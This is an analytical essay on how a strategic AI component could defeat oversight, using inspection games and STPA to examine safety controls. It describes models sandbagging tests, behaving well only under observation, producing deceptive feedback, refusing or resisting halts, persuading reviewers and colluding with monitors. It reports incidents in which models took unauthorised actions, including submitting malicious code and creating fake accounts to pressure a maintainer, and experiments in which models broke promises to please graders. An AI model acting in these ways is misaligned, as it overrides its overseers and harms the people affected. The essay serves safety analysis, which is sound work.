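Inspection can also prevent unsafe behaviour by deterring it. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which one side decides how often to inspect and the other decides whether to break the rules. In the simplest version, a component gains g if it acts unsafely and nobody detects it, and loses b if inspectors catch it. If they inspect a share q of its actions, the expected value of an unsafe action is (1 − q)g − qb. This is negative, and the component is deterred, when q is greater than g/(g + b).

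If the penalty for being caught, b, is nine times the component's potential gain, g, inspecting slightly more than 10% of its actions is enough to deter it. The 5% inspection rate in the payment audit would deter the agent only if b were more than 19 times g. These figures assume that inspections catch every violation they examine and that the component cannot predict them. A component that can predict every inspection can avoid even a very large penalty by committing violations only when it will not be inspected.

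If inspection takes a lot of effort and every result is clean, the inspectors have a reason to inspect less, which gives the component a reason to start breaking the rules again. In the standard solution, the inspectors end up at exactly the threshold rate, and the component breaks the rules just often enough to make inspection worth the effort. A larger penalty then reduces inspections but not violations. A safety team can avoid this by fixing its inspection rate in advance and keeping to it even when results stay clean.

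Volkswagen could at least estimate b. In April 2014 a task force briefed a supervisor on the possible consequences of discovery, including fines for each vehicle, but the supervisors decided to keep hiding the software. The company later agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. For the software itself b did not exist, since no fine could change what it did, so inspectors could deter only the people behind it.

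It is unclear what b would be for an AI model. A model has no money to lose, and although its controllers can shut it down, retrain it or restrict its access, these work as penalties only if the model tends to avoid them, which may vary by model or task. A company may also run thousands of copies of a model, and the prospect of shutdown might have little effect on one copy's behavior if the others can carry on.

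Kovařík and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming the payoffs, as they acknowledge. Their formula is very sensitive to these assumptions. They set the value of not being deployed at 0 and the value of each vulnerability in real use at 1. If the assistant places no value on writing secure code in real use, it introduces a vulnerability about once in 1,000 tasks. If it values each secure task at 0.001, the formula gives a best rate of zero, because the assistant has too much to lose from being caught. If it values each secure task at −1, so that secure work is worse for it than not being deployed, it introduces vulnerabilities in about half of all tasks and the tests almost certainly catch it. Nobody knows how to measure these values in a real model precisely enough to choose between these predictions.

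### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts had a similar debate about terrorists. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced a computer model to assess the risk of attacks with each of 28 biological agents. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' decisions, and the model combined these estimates in an event tree, a branching diagram of what might follow from each step.

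A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the assessment and recommended in 2008 that officials not use it until the department had corrected it. The committee found mathematical errors and also objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random, an approach it considered suitable only for hazards such as natural disasters. Terrorists observe defences and look for weaknesses in them, so the probability that they choose a given attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input". In one model the committee proposed, the defender invests first, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then deals with the attack. The committee still considered probability the right tool for expressing uncertainty.

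Louis Anthony Cox's *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) criticised the formula behind several other official methods. "Threat" is the probability of an attack, "vulnerability" the probability that it succeeds and "consequence" the harm it does. Multiplying the three ignores correlations between them, which arise, for example, when attackers prefer poorly defended targets. Cox favoured models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence on that basis.

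Ezell and four colleagues defended probabilistic methods in 2010, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011) replied with small examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking chooses the middle one. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look unlikely to succeed. The attacks the experts consider most likely therefore never happen, whatever ranking they produce.

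Another example works even if the analysis stays secret. An attacker must choose between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for each. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a conventional analysis recommends defending only against B.

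Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it; otherwise the attacker tries A. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000). Defending against both saves 576,000 (480,000 from attacks with B and 96,000 from attacks with A). If the attacker cannot find out in advance, defending only against B is better, so the right defence depends on what the attacker will know when choosing an attack.

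Ezell and a co-author replied in a letter to the journal. According to *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), they objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods tested on toy examples would work on real problems. Brown and Cox responded that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

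Brown and Cox are right about the general claim, but a counterexample does not show how often the problem matters in practice, so Ezell's second objection still partly holds. They use probabilities throughout the example of the two plans and accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but they reject a probability that stays the same when the defence or the attacker's information changes. Where the defender cannot tell what the attacker will learn, Brown and Cox recommend considering the whole range of possible attack probabilities and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

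STPA does not multiply probabilities, so most of this criticism does not apply to it directly. The criticism still matters when choosing remedies, because a strategic component, like the enemy in the friendly-fire example, may react to them. An AI model may also have a good deal of information about its defenders, and such information can change an attacker's choices. In the example of the two plans, the probability of attack A rises from 0 to 0.4 solely because the attacker can find out whether B will work. Kovařík and colleagues note that developers train models on a large part of the internet, so a model might recognise any published test, much as Brown and Cox's attacker knows the experts' ranking. Developers have more influence over this than counter-terrorism officials do, since they choose much of the training data and can keep some tests and inspection schedules away from the model.

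## Which parts of the control loop fail when a component anticipates its controllers?

A component that anticipates its controllers can cause failures in every part of the control loop. Analysts can describe nearly all of these failures using STPA's existing categories, but a list of scenarios, however long, does not show whether the component could find another.

The example is again the AI agent that maintains payment software. An engineer gives the agent its tasks and reviews its changes, an automated monitor reads its log, and a safety team can halt it.

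### A list of causes, part by part

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) went through the control loop and listed ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. They meant the list to prompt analysts looking for loss scenarios in step 4. It includes slow regulators and complacent staff as well as AI systems with goals of their own.

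The list covers one simple arrangement, in which human controllers oversee a process that contains an AI system, and only while that system is operating. Barrett and colleagues left out groups of interacting AI agents, systems that modify themselves or their own training, and AI systems that act as controllers or assist human ones. They also left out malicious people, and they included the management and regulators above the controllers only as a source of safety rules. They call the list preliminary and do not claim it is exhaustive.

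The table shows the three entries most relevant to a strategic component. The researchers use "deceptive alignment" to mean that an AI system behaves as its developers want during tests while pursuing different goals.

| Entry | What the controllers believe | What the AI system does | Part of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | Tests before deployment have shown that the system has the right goals | Behaves well when it recognises a test, and pursues its own goals when detection is unlikely | Process model |
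| Hidden capability | The system is weaker than it really is | Uses abilities that the safeguards were not built to handle | Process model |
| Refusal of commands | The system has the goals its designers intended | Complies only when a command supports its own goals or does not interfere with them | Controlled process in the discussion, process model in the worked tables |

### Beliefs that rest on recognised tests

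Leveson and Thomas tell analysts looking for the false belief behind an unsafe command to consider beliefs about the controlled process's present state, what it can do, and what it will do next. A safety team's belief that an agent will behave in use as it did in tests therefore fits an existing category.

The analysts then have to explain the belief. The handbook lists four possible explanations: the feedback was wrong, the controller misread or ignored it, it did not arrive in time, or it did not exist. If the agent recognised the tests, the results were still an accurate record of what it did in them, and the team read that record correctly. The best explanation is that the necessary feedback did not exist, because nobody had observed the agent when it expected to be unobserved. An analyst who blamed a misreading might recommend better training for the team, which would help only by making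 them trust the tests less.

Barrett and colleagues list six entries for the process model, most of which do not need a strategic component. In one, developers accidentally train a system on a slightly wrong goal, and their tests do not distinguish that goal from the right one. For example, the payment agent might have learned to make the software pass its checks when the developers wanted it to make the software correct. A test containing a bug that the checks miss would expose the difference. But if the agent recognises tests, a new test will help only if the agent mistakes it for real work.

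The entry on hidden capability combines two causes. New abilities can emerge unnoticed, in which case more testing may well reveal them. An AI system can also do badly in tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and it can do so again when retested. Both causes create the same danger in operation but need different remedies, so analysts would do better to record them separately.

Both entries also fall partly outside the list's scope, because the list covers only operation and the tests take place before deployment, in a different loop with different controllers. The list therefore includes the false belief that the operating team inherits but not its origin. To show how it arose, analysts at the payment company would also need to draw the testing loop, with the test designers as controllers and the agent as the process they are trying to observe.

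### Feedback that the component produces

STPA analysts already look for feedback that is false, late, or accurate but misleading, such as a wheel speed of zero when an aircraft is still moving on locked wheels.

Barrett and colleagues show how an AI system could cause such problems itself. In their example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag bomb plots, and human overseers check samples of both the conversations it flagged and those it did not. In one scenario, the agent can predict which conversations the overseers will check, and it follows its instructions only in those. In another, it alters conversations so that its decisions about them appear correct. Either way, the overseers think the agent is working better than it is and do not correct it.

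STPA can classify each scenario. The altered conversations are incorrect feedback. The predicted sample resembles the locked wheels, since every reading is accurate but gives a wrong impression of the whole. However, the component creates that impression in response to being monitored, whereas measuring the wheels' speed doesn't cause them to lock.

Barrett and colleagues put deceptive feedback under several headings. They discuss it with the controlled process, treat it as a sensor problem in the intelligence example, and attribute it to a flawed process model in the full list. They acknowledge that most scenarios involve more than one part of the loop. This overlap matters little to an analyst who only wants prompts, but a company that assigned each part of the loop to a different team could leave nobody responsible for deceptive feedback.

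The usual remedy is to get feedback from a source other than the component. The payment company could compare the agent's account of its work with the bank's record of transfers. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents work on its own software. One of their requirements is that people can see critical monitoring data before automated components filter or interpret it. This requirement would be hard to meet on a large scale. From AI companies' public statements, they estimate that people review only tens of cases a week, so automated filters must handle almost everything else.

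Independent feedback may not stay independent. Carlucci and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent's code, tests and documentation become part of the codebase, and the agent and its reviewers later use them as a standard for what is normal. The agent's mistakes can then end up in the tests that are supposed to catch them. This can happen without any strategy, but an agent that understood the cycle could use its current work to influence how people judge its later work.

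### Commands that the component follows when they suit it

Analysts can easily record a refused halt in STPA, but it is less clear which part of the control loop they should assign the cause to. Barrett and colleagues treat refusal as a fault of the controlled process in their discussion, but their worked tables list the same scenario as an unsafe control action by the controllers. In the tables, the controllers fail to use the kill switch, or use it for the wrong length of time, because they are mistaken about the system's goals.

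The safety team might never order a halt, in which case it needs better information about the agent. Or it might order a halt that has no effect, and then it needs a way to stop the agent without the agent's cooperation.

Carlucci and colleagues include reliance on cooperation among their 35 general types of loss scenario, but treat it as an ordinary software problem. If a program has to take part in its own shutdown, a program that has stopped responding can delay the shutdown indefinitely. When normal shutdown fails, they recommend that the company stop the agent through the underlying infrastructure, cut it off from the network or withdraw its credentials. As in the friendly-fire example, the danger does not depend on the cause. The remedies don't either, provided the agent cannot interfere with them, so the team can prevent the loss without knowing whether the agent is stuck or resisting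 shutdown.

The team also has to check whether the halt worked. According to Leveson and Thomas, controllers commonly make the mistake of assuming that an earlier command took effect, especially if they have no feedback showing that it didn't. In the payment example, that feedback should come from the machines the agent runs on, not from the agent.

A component can also obey commands for the wrong reasons. In another scenario that Barrett and colleagues describe, the chat-monitoring agent appears to follow orders, but only because they match what it would have done anyway. When the controllers change an order, the agent does not respond as they predicted. Similarly, if the payment agent has followed every instruction for a year, the team knows only how it responds to instructions it had no reason to refuse. The agent may have more reason to avoid a halt. Practice halts would provide some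 evidence of how it would respond, but it might recognise them as practice.

Some refusals could be justified. Barrett and colleagues imagine that the intelligence agency orders its agent to flag every conversation containing a certain term. The agent refuses because it works out that the false alarms would overwhelm the staff. If the controllers then force it to comply, they increase the risk of missing a real plot. Controllers may be unable to tell a justified refusal from a self-serving one, particularly when the only explanation comes from the agent. The payment company could avoid having to judge this in an emergency by deciding beforehand that the agent must always stop first and object afterwards. It would still have to design the halt so that it leaves the accounts consistent.

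### Controllers who are too slow, dependent or persuaded

A controller can have accurate beliefs and still choose the wrong command. Leveson and Thomas attribute this to an inadequate control algorithm. The algorithm may have been wrong from the start, been badly implemented, or become unsuitable over time.

The simplest problem is that controllers can be too slow. In the imaginary company that Carlucci and colleagues analysed, a suspicious interaction reaches a human reviewer about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that started its next task immediately and acted every ten seconds would take 180 more actions in that time. The company might already have deployed the agent's code before the monitor's warning arrived. Barrett and colleagues add that controllers who are too slow to react must rely on predictions, which are likely to be poor for a fast and complex AI system.

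STPA covers this as a command given too late, but a strategic component can also plan around the delay. An ordinary agent's mistake may or may not do its damage within half an hour, while an agent that knows about the delay can choose actions that do their damage in that time. Carlucci and colleagues would have the company slow the agent down, or hold back its output, until oversight catches up. Holding back output is especially useful because the agent gains nothing from timing its actions if none of them takes effect before review.

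Controllers may also depend on the system too heavily to restrict it. Barrett and colleagues describe people who know they should take an AI system offline but do not, because revenue, essential services or their own reputations depend on it. If the payment agent also processes refunds, the safety team may hesitate to halt it over a suspicion. Carlucci and colleagues note that halting a system that was working normally can also make staff less willing to order the next halt or comply with it.

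Organisations also relax safeguards after a period without accidents, which Barrett and colleagues warn may have been luck. Another possibility is that a strategic component behaved well because the safeguards were in place. Since controllers tend to reward a clean record with more freedom, such a component has a reason to produce one.

Barrett and colleagues give five entries for the control algorithm, none of which concerns persuasion. Carlucci and colleagues come closer with a problem in code review. The engineer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and then tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently. They think this affects even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The effect doesn't require a strategic agent, but such an agent could write its explanations to exploit it.

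The engineer might understand a change perfectly well and still accept the agent's argument that something so small needs no review. The standard loop represents this kind of persuasion poorly. It treats the agent's explanation as feedback, which updates the controller's beliefs, so analysts naturally look for a false belief. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, uses a more detailed model that separates how a controller interprets information, what it believes, what it is responsible for and how it decides. Thomas also notes that some controllers develop and change their own responsibilities. With this model, analysts can ask whether the agent's explanations have changed what the engineer considers part of the job.

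They might also find the problem through the handbook's security question of whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw into the control algorithm, but they would first have to consider the agent a possible adversary.

### A lower level that understands the upper one

An AI agent may understand its controllers better than they understand it, which would reverse the usual assumption that the higher level can judge the lower one. At the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards. The company also asks its AI model to look for weaknesses in the restricted environment where the model runs. This may reveal weaknesses that people have missed, but engineers cannot inspect the agent's reasoning the way the agent can inspect its safeguards. The company tries to keep some of its advantage by not telling the model about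 known gaps in monitoring.

STPA can accommodate part of this reversal. The payment agent is a controller of the payment software, so it has a process model, which Leveson and Thomas say can include beliefs about other controllers. Analysts can therefore write down what the agent believes about the engineer and the safety team. Barrett and colleagues also allow for an AI system that models its controllers, and they mention possible "control inversion", in which the system comes to control the people who are supposed to control it.

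The rules for drawing the diagram cause more difficulty. A report that the payment agent words to get a restriction lifted counts as feedback, as a pilot's declaration of an emergency does, because the agent has no authority over the safety team. Analysts look for unsafe control actions only among commands, so they do not systematically ask when it would be dangerous for the agent to send, withhold or delay a report. They consider the report only in step 4, when they are explaining someone else's command. Of all the failures in the loop, this is the one the method comes closest to missing, although an analyst could still draw a second diagram in which the agent controls the team through its reports.

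The problem may extend above the safety team. In an essay on Leveson's book (2026), a former risk modeller at the UK government's AI Security Institute argues that AI systems can in principle "act back on any level" of the hierarchy meant to control them. The essay's examples include tampering with the logs that a company relies on, influencing lawmakers, and automating research so that fewer people can notice or report a problem. Most of these fall outside the scope Barrett and colleagues set. The payment company might create a similar problem by asking the agent to help write the monitor's rules. If analysts know about that connection, they can add it to the diagram and ask whether someone independent of the agent should write the rules.

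### Checks that share a blind spot

Redundancy consists of several loops around the same process, with the engineer, the monitor and the safety team each checking the agent in a different way. Since STPA analysts do not delete an unsafe control action just because a backup exists, they are less likely than other engineers to trust a low combined failure rate. Thomas illustrates the danger with the Mars Polar Lander, where the movement of the legs could produce false touchdown signals without any sensor failing. An assessor who considered only sensor failures might reason that all three touchdown sensors would have to fail at once for the software to receive a false reading, and put the chance at one in a billion.

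Analysts examine each failure separately: the engineer does not reject a change, the monitor does not flag it, and the safety team does not halt the agent. They will find a weakness common to all three checks only if they compare the scenarios behind these failures. In the payment example, they might discover that all three checks rely on the agent's own description of its work. The monitor may also be a model similar to the agent, and Carlucci and colleagues report that AI companies recognise a risk of collusion between such models.

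Checks that were once independent can also weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company where one set of policies governs the agent's permissions, the monitoring and the code review. Over months, exceptions to the permissions accumulate, and the number of changes grows while the number of reviewers does not. Staff also remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but all of them reduce control.

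Removing a rule that has never caught anything is much more reasonable for random faults than for a strategic component. A random fault is probably rare if the rule has never caught it, but a strategic component may be avoiding the behaviour because of the rule.

Carlucci and colleagues studied this gradual weakening with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's and machines' work combine. They point out that FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. STPA doesn't require this assumption, so an analyst can write "the agent chooses a change that all three checks miss" as a loss scenario. However, as the example of the reviewer and the scanner showed, the analyst can learn little from the checks' record with accidents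 about how often the agent would succeed.

### Representing a failure and bounding it

Thomas sorts loss scenarios into four classes, and each has an equivalent in the payment example. The engineer may have good information and approve a dangerous change anyway, perhaps after reading a persuasive explanation. A misleading report may keep the safety team from ordering a halt. The team may order a halt that never reaches the agent, or one that reaches the agent and has no effect. The classes seem to cover every case, since something must go wrong with the information, the decision, the delivery or the response.

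One of Thomas's aims was to help reviewers check whether a set of scenarios is complete. The classes help because a reviewer can quickly see if nobody has considered, for example, a halt command that never arrives. But they don't give a complete list of causes within each class. Thomas's list of common causes for the first class ends in "etc.", and the quicker of the two ways to fill in the details is to ask experts on the system why a controller would make such a decision. This took less than 15 minutes on one real project. It works well if the experts designed the controller or have done its job. Nobody designed an AI agent's reasons in the same sense, so the experts have less knowledge to draw on.

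STPA is good at representing failures, even those of strategic components. Analysts can write a failure down as a loss scenario and connect it to an unsafe control action and a hazard. But producing more scenarios does not by itself bound the component, which requires stating a limit on the harm it could cause that holds whatever it does.

Suppose an unsafe change could come about in 20 ways, and analysts find and prevent 19 of them. If accidents happen equally often in each way, this prevents 95% of them. But a strategic agent that can find the remaining way can still make the change at any time. The analysts' records would show the same 19 scenarios and 19 remedies in both cases. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, no hazard analysis technique guarantees that analysts will find every route to a loss of control.

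Analysts may be unable to bound a scenario even after they have found it. In the drone wargame, the red team proposed putting specially designed patterns on intruders so that the computer vision model would not detect them. The blue team had considered defences, such as training the model on similar patterns. Walsh and colleagues did not declare a winner and concluded that someone would have to test the attack in practice. Tests can settle such questions for a vision model, but they are less conclusive for an agent that might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

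How analysts produce their lists of dangers can add to the uncertainty. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked, and a separate instance of it to group them into general types. They warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and describe the result as a set of candidates. If analysts used the model they were analysing, or a close relative, the list would itself be feedback from the component. The model could then omit a danger because of a blind spot or, if it were strategic, on purpose.

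New safeguards create a further difficulty because a strategic component responds to them. Suppose the payment company adds a program that compares the agent's summaries with its log. With an ordinary agent, analysts could cross off the scenario about inaccurate summaries and then look for problems the program might introduce, many of which they could find by studying it. With a strategic agent, they would also have to ask how the agent will behave once it expects the comparison. Their earlier scenarios don't cover this because they describe an agent that did not expect the comparison. If the analysts add another safeguard in response, they would have to ask how the agent will behave once it expects that one too.

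The analysts can escape this cycle if they find a safeguard that works even when the agent knows all about it. Limiting what the agent can do is more promising than guessing why it might act. If the agent cannot change customer records, the company does not need a complete list of reasons why it might want to. STPA can help identify such limits because analysts turn each unsafe control action into a constraint before they look for its causes. But the company has to enforce the constraint, and the analysts can limit only those routes to the records that they have drawn in their diagram.

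## Do present AI systems behave strategically towards their overseers?

In some experiments they do. Researchers have changed how AI models behave by changing what the models expect from the people and programs that judge them. Other findings that look like strategy seem to show poor judgement, and training can produce misleading habits without any planning by the model. This difference matters to an analyst because engineers can study a habit and design around it, whereas a strategic component may respond to the new design.

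### Recognising a test

A model can hold back in tests only if it can recognise them. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, the highest of any model tested, and people scored 0.92.

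A model that recognises a test is behaving strategically only if it then changes its behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They trained models to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or failing a test on purpose. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, and the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

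The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. Schoen and colleagues intervened on that reasoning and found evidence that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. This is strategic behaviour as defined here, because the task stays the same and only the expectation of being observed changes. The researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part of the fall in covert actions.

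The share of tests that a model recognises as tests matters a great deal. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, never acts covertly in those, and acts covertly in 0.4% of tests overall. Its rate in the tests it mistakes for real work would then be 4%, which is the rate a safety team would need to know.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* explains that it tested them under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In July 2026 the institute asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people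 and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute still did not know how far the model had believed this.

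Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether the belief explained the attack. They took the running summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added statements that implied or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation. They then let the model continue, with a simulator responding to its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summaries and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

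After about four additions of evidence about the maintainer, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It attacked anyway, and still did so in every sample with 16 additions. Adding a section that stated "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Instructions about scope would also normally come from a user or developer, not from a summary of earlier work.

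Correcting the mistake about the maintainer made no difference, so an honest mistake is not enough to explain the attack. But the replays don't show that Mythos 5 was acting strategically either, since nothing in them suggests that it attacked because it thought nobody was looking.

The gap between the model's answers and its actions looks more suspicious, because a model that hid its intentions from questioners would show the same gap. However, answering a direct question differs from working through a long task, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of being watched. Another explanation, which Järviniemi and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that the training meant to make the model act as its developers intend may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

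Five other models also attacked frequently in circumstances where they said that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three Anthropic models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) but not in the rest.

Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of the replays. Its reasoning also showed more awareness that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They based this suggestion on reading the transcripts, which is weaker evidence than the interventions in the 2025 study. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models' restraint comes from better training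 or from awareness of being evaluated. If awareness explains it, the restraint is strategic and may not last in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

A model's belief that it is in a test can make it behave better or worse. Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets on the grounds that they were simulated, while other models generally showed restraint when they suspected that someone was judging their conduct. An analyst therefore needs to record more than the fact that a model "knew it was a test". Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models also write this in real use.

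### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic had by then investigated four other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In each case the instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the incident that worried the company most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

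When Anthropic first disclosed three of these incidents in July, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also found recklessness, a willingness to cause harm while narrowly pursuing a task.

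Neither fault depends on who is watching, but one smaller result does fit the definition of strategy. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This concerns what the model said after the attack, not the attack itself, and Anthropic presents the assurance as one of several influences that made the answers inconsistent. The result is still a reason for safety teams that rely on interviewing a model after an incident to seek other evidence.

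Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in any of the four incidents. It was assessing its own product, but it has agreed to let an outside evaluation group, METR, examine the transcripts and interview employees.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company says this is because it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Like the flight simulator that lacked the dip of the nose, the tests left out a condition that mattered, and Anthropic has since added it. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious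 about what the figures imply for real use.

### Feedback that goes wrong without a plan to deceive

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read this chain of thought for signs of trouble. Training can make the chain of thought less useful to monitors even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a shortcut earns points, but the grader deducts some if the written reasoning mentions it. Attempts that take the shortcut and happen not to mention it then score best, so they become more common. A team that counted only the mentions would wrongly think the model was taking the shortcut less often. Training can produce this result even if the model has no representation of the penalty.

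A model trained in this way might omit its shortcuts from its reasoning whether or not it expected anyone to read it. It would not be responding strategically to monitoring, so an experiment comparing monitored with unmonitored runs would find no difference. The safety team would be just as badly misinformed, but in this case developers can prevent the problem by changing the training.

Written reasoning can also become harder to read without any penalty. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proved that training in which a program checks whether the model's answers are right allows the model's reasoning to drift without limit from ordinary language, while training on example answers does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when models learned reasoning tasks they could not already do. Koller also proved that developers cannot limit the drift without limiting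 the reward the model can expect, which suggests a trade-off between performance and readable reasoning.

Reasoning in plain English can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. This difference supports the usual remedy of taking feedback from a source other than the component's own account, even though Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone.

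### Models that side with their grader

A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described an OpenAI grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

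Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and breaking the promise was the way to finish it. The researchers used versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
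|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought its grader wanted. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. Other tests used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader rose during training, while its behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations and uncertain in the other two.

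These results show strategy in the defined sense, because the task is fixed and only the overseer's expected response changes. The experiment varied the grader's preferences but always included a grader, so it doesn't show what the late version would do without one. The models were also unfinished versions that OpenAI had not given safety training.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every case, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to that model's training. Their explanation is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but a method biased towards finding that models please the grader would give the same result.

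At least one attempt to reproduce the effect has failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One person's attempt on one model does not overturn the o3 results, but it is evidence against assuming that all training of this kind makes models side with their graders.

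Models may also take account of a grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity instead of its words found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. The finding does not by itself show that this awareness changed how the model behaved.

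### Why training might favour such traits

Biologists use the Price equation to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, with the model's attempts at a task as the population. In its standard form the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where z is the level of the trait in an attempt, w is how strongly training reinforces that attempt, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which raises the trait if attempts that show it tend to earn more reward. The second is transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself from one round to the next.

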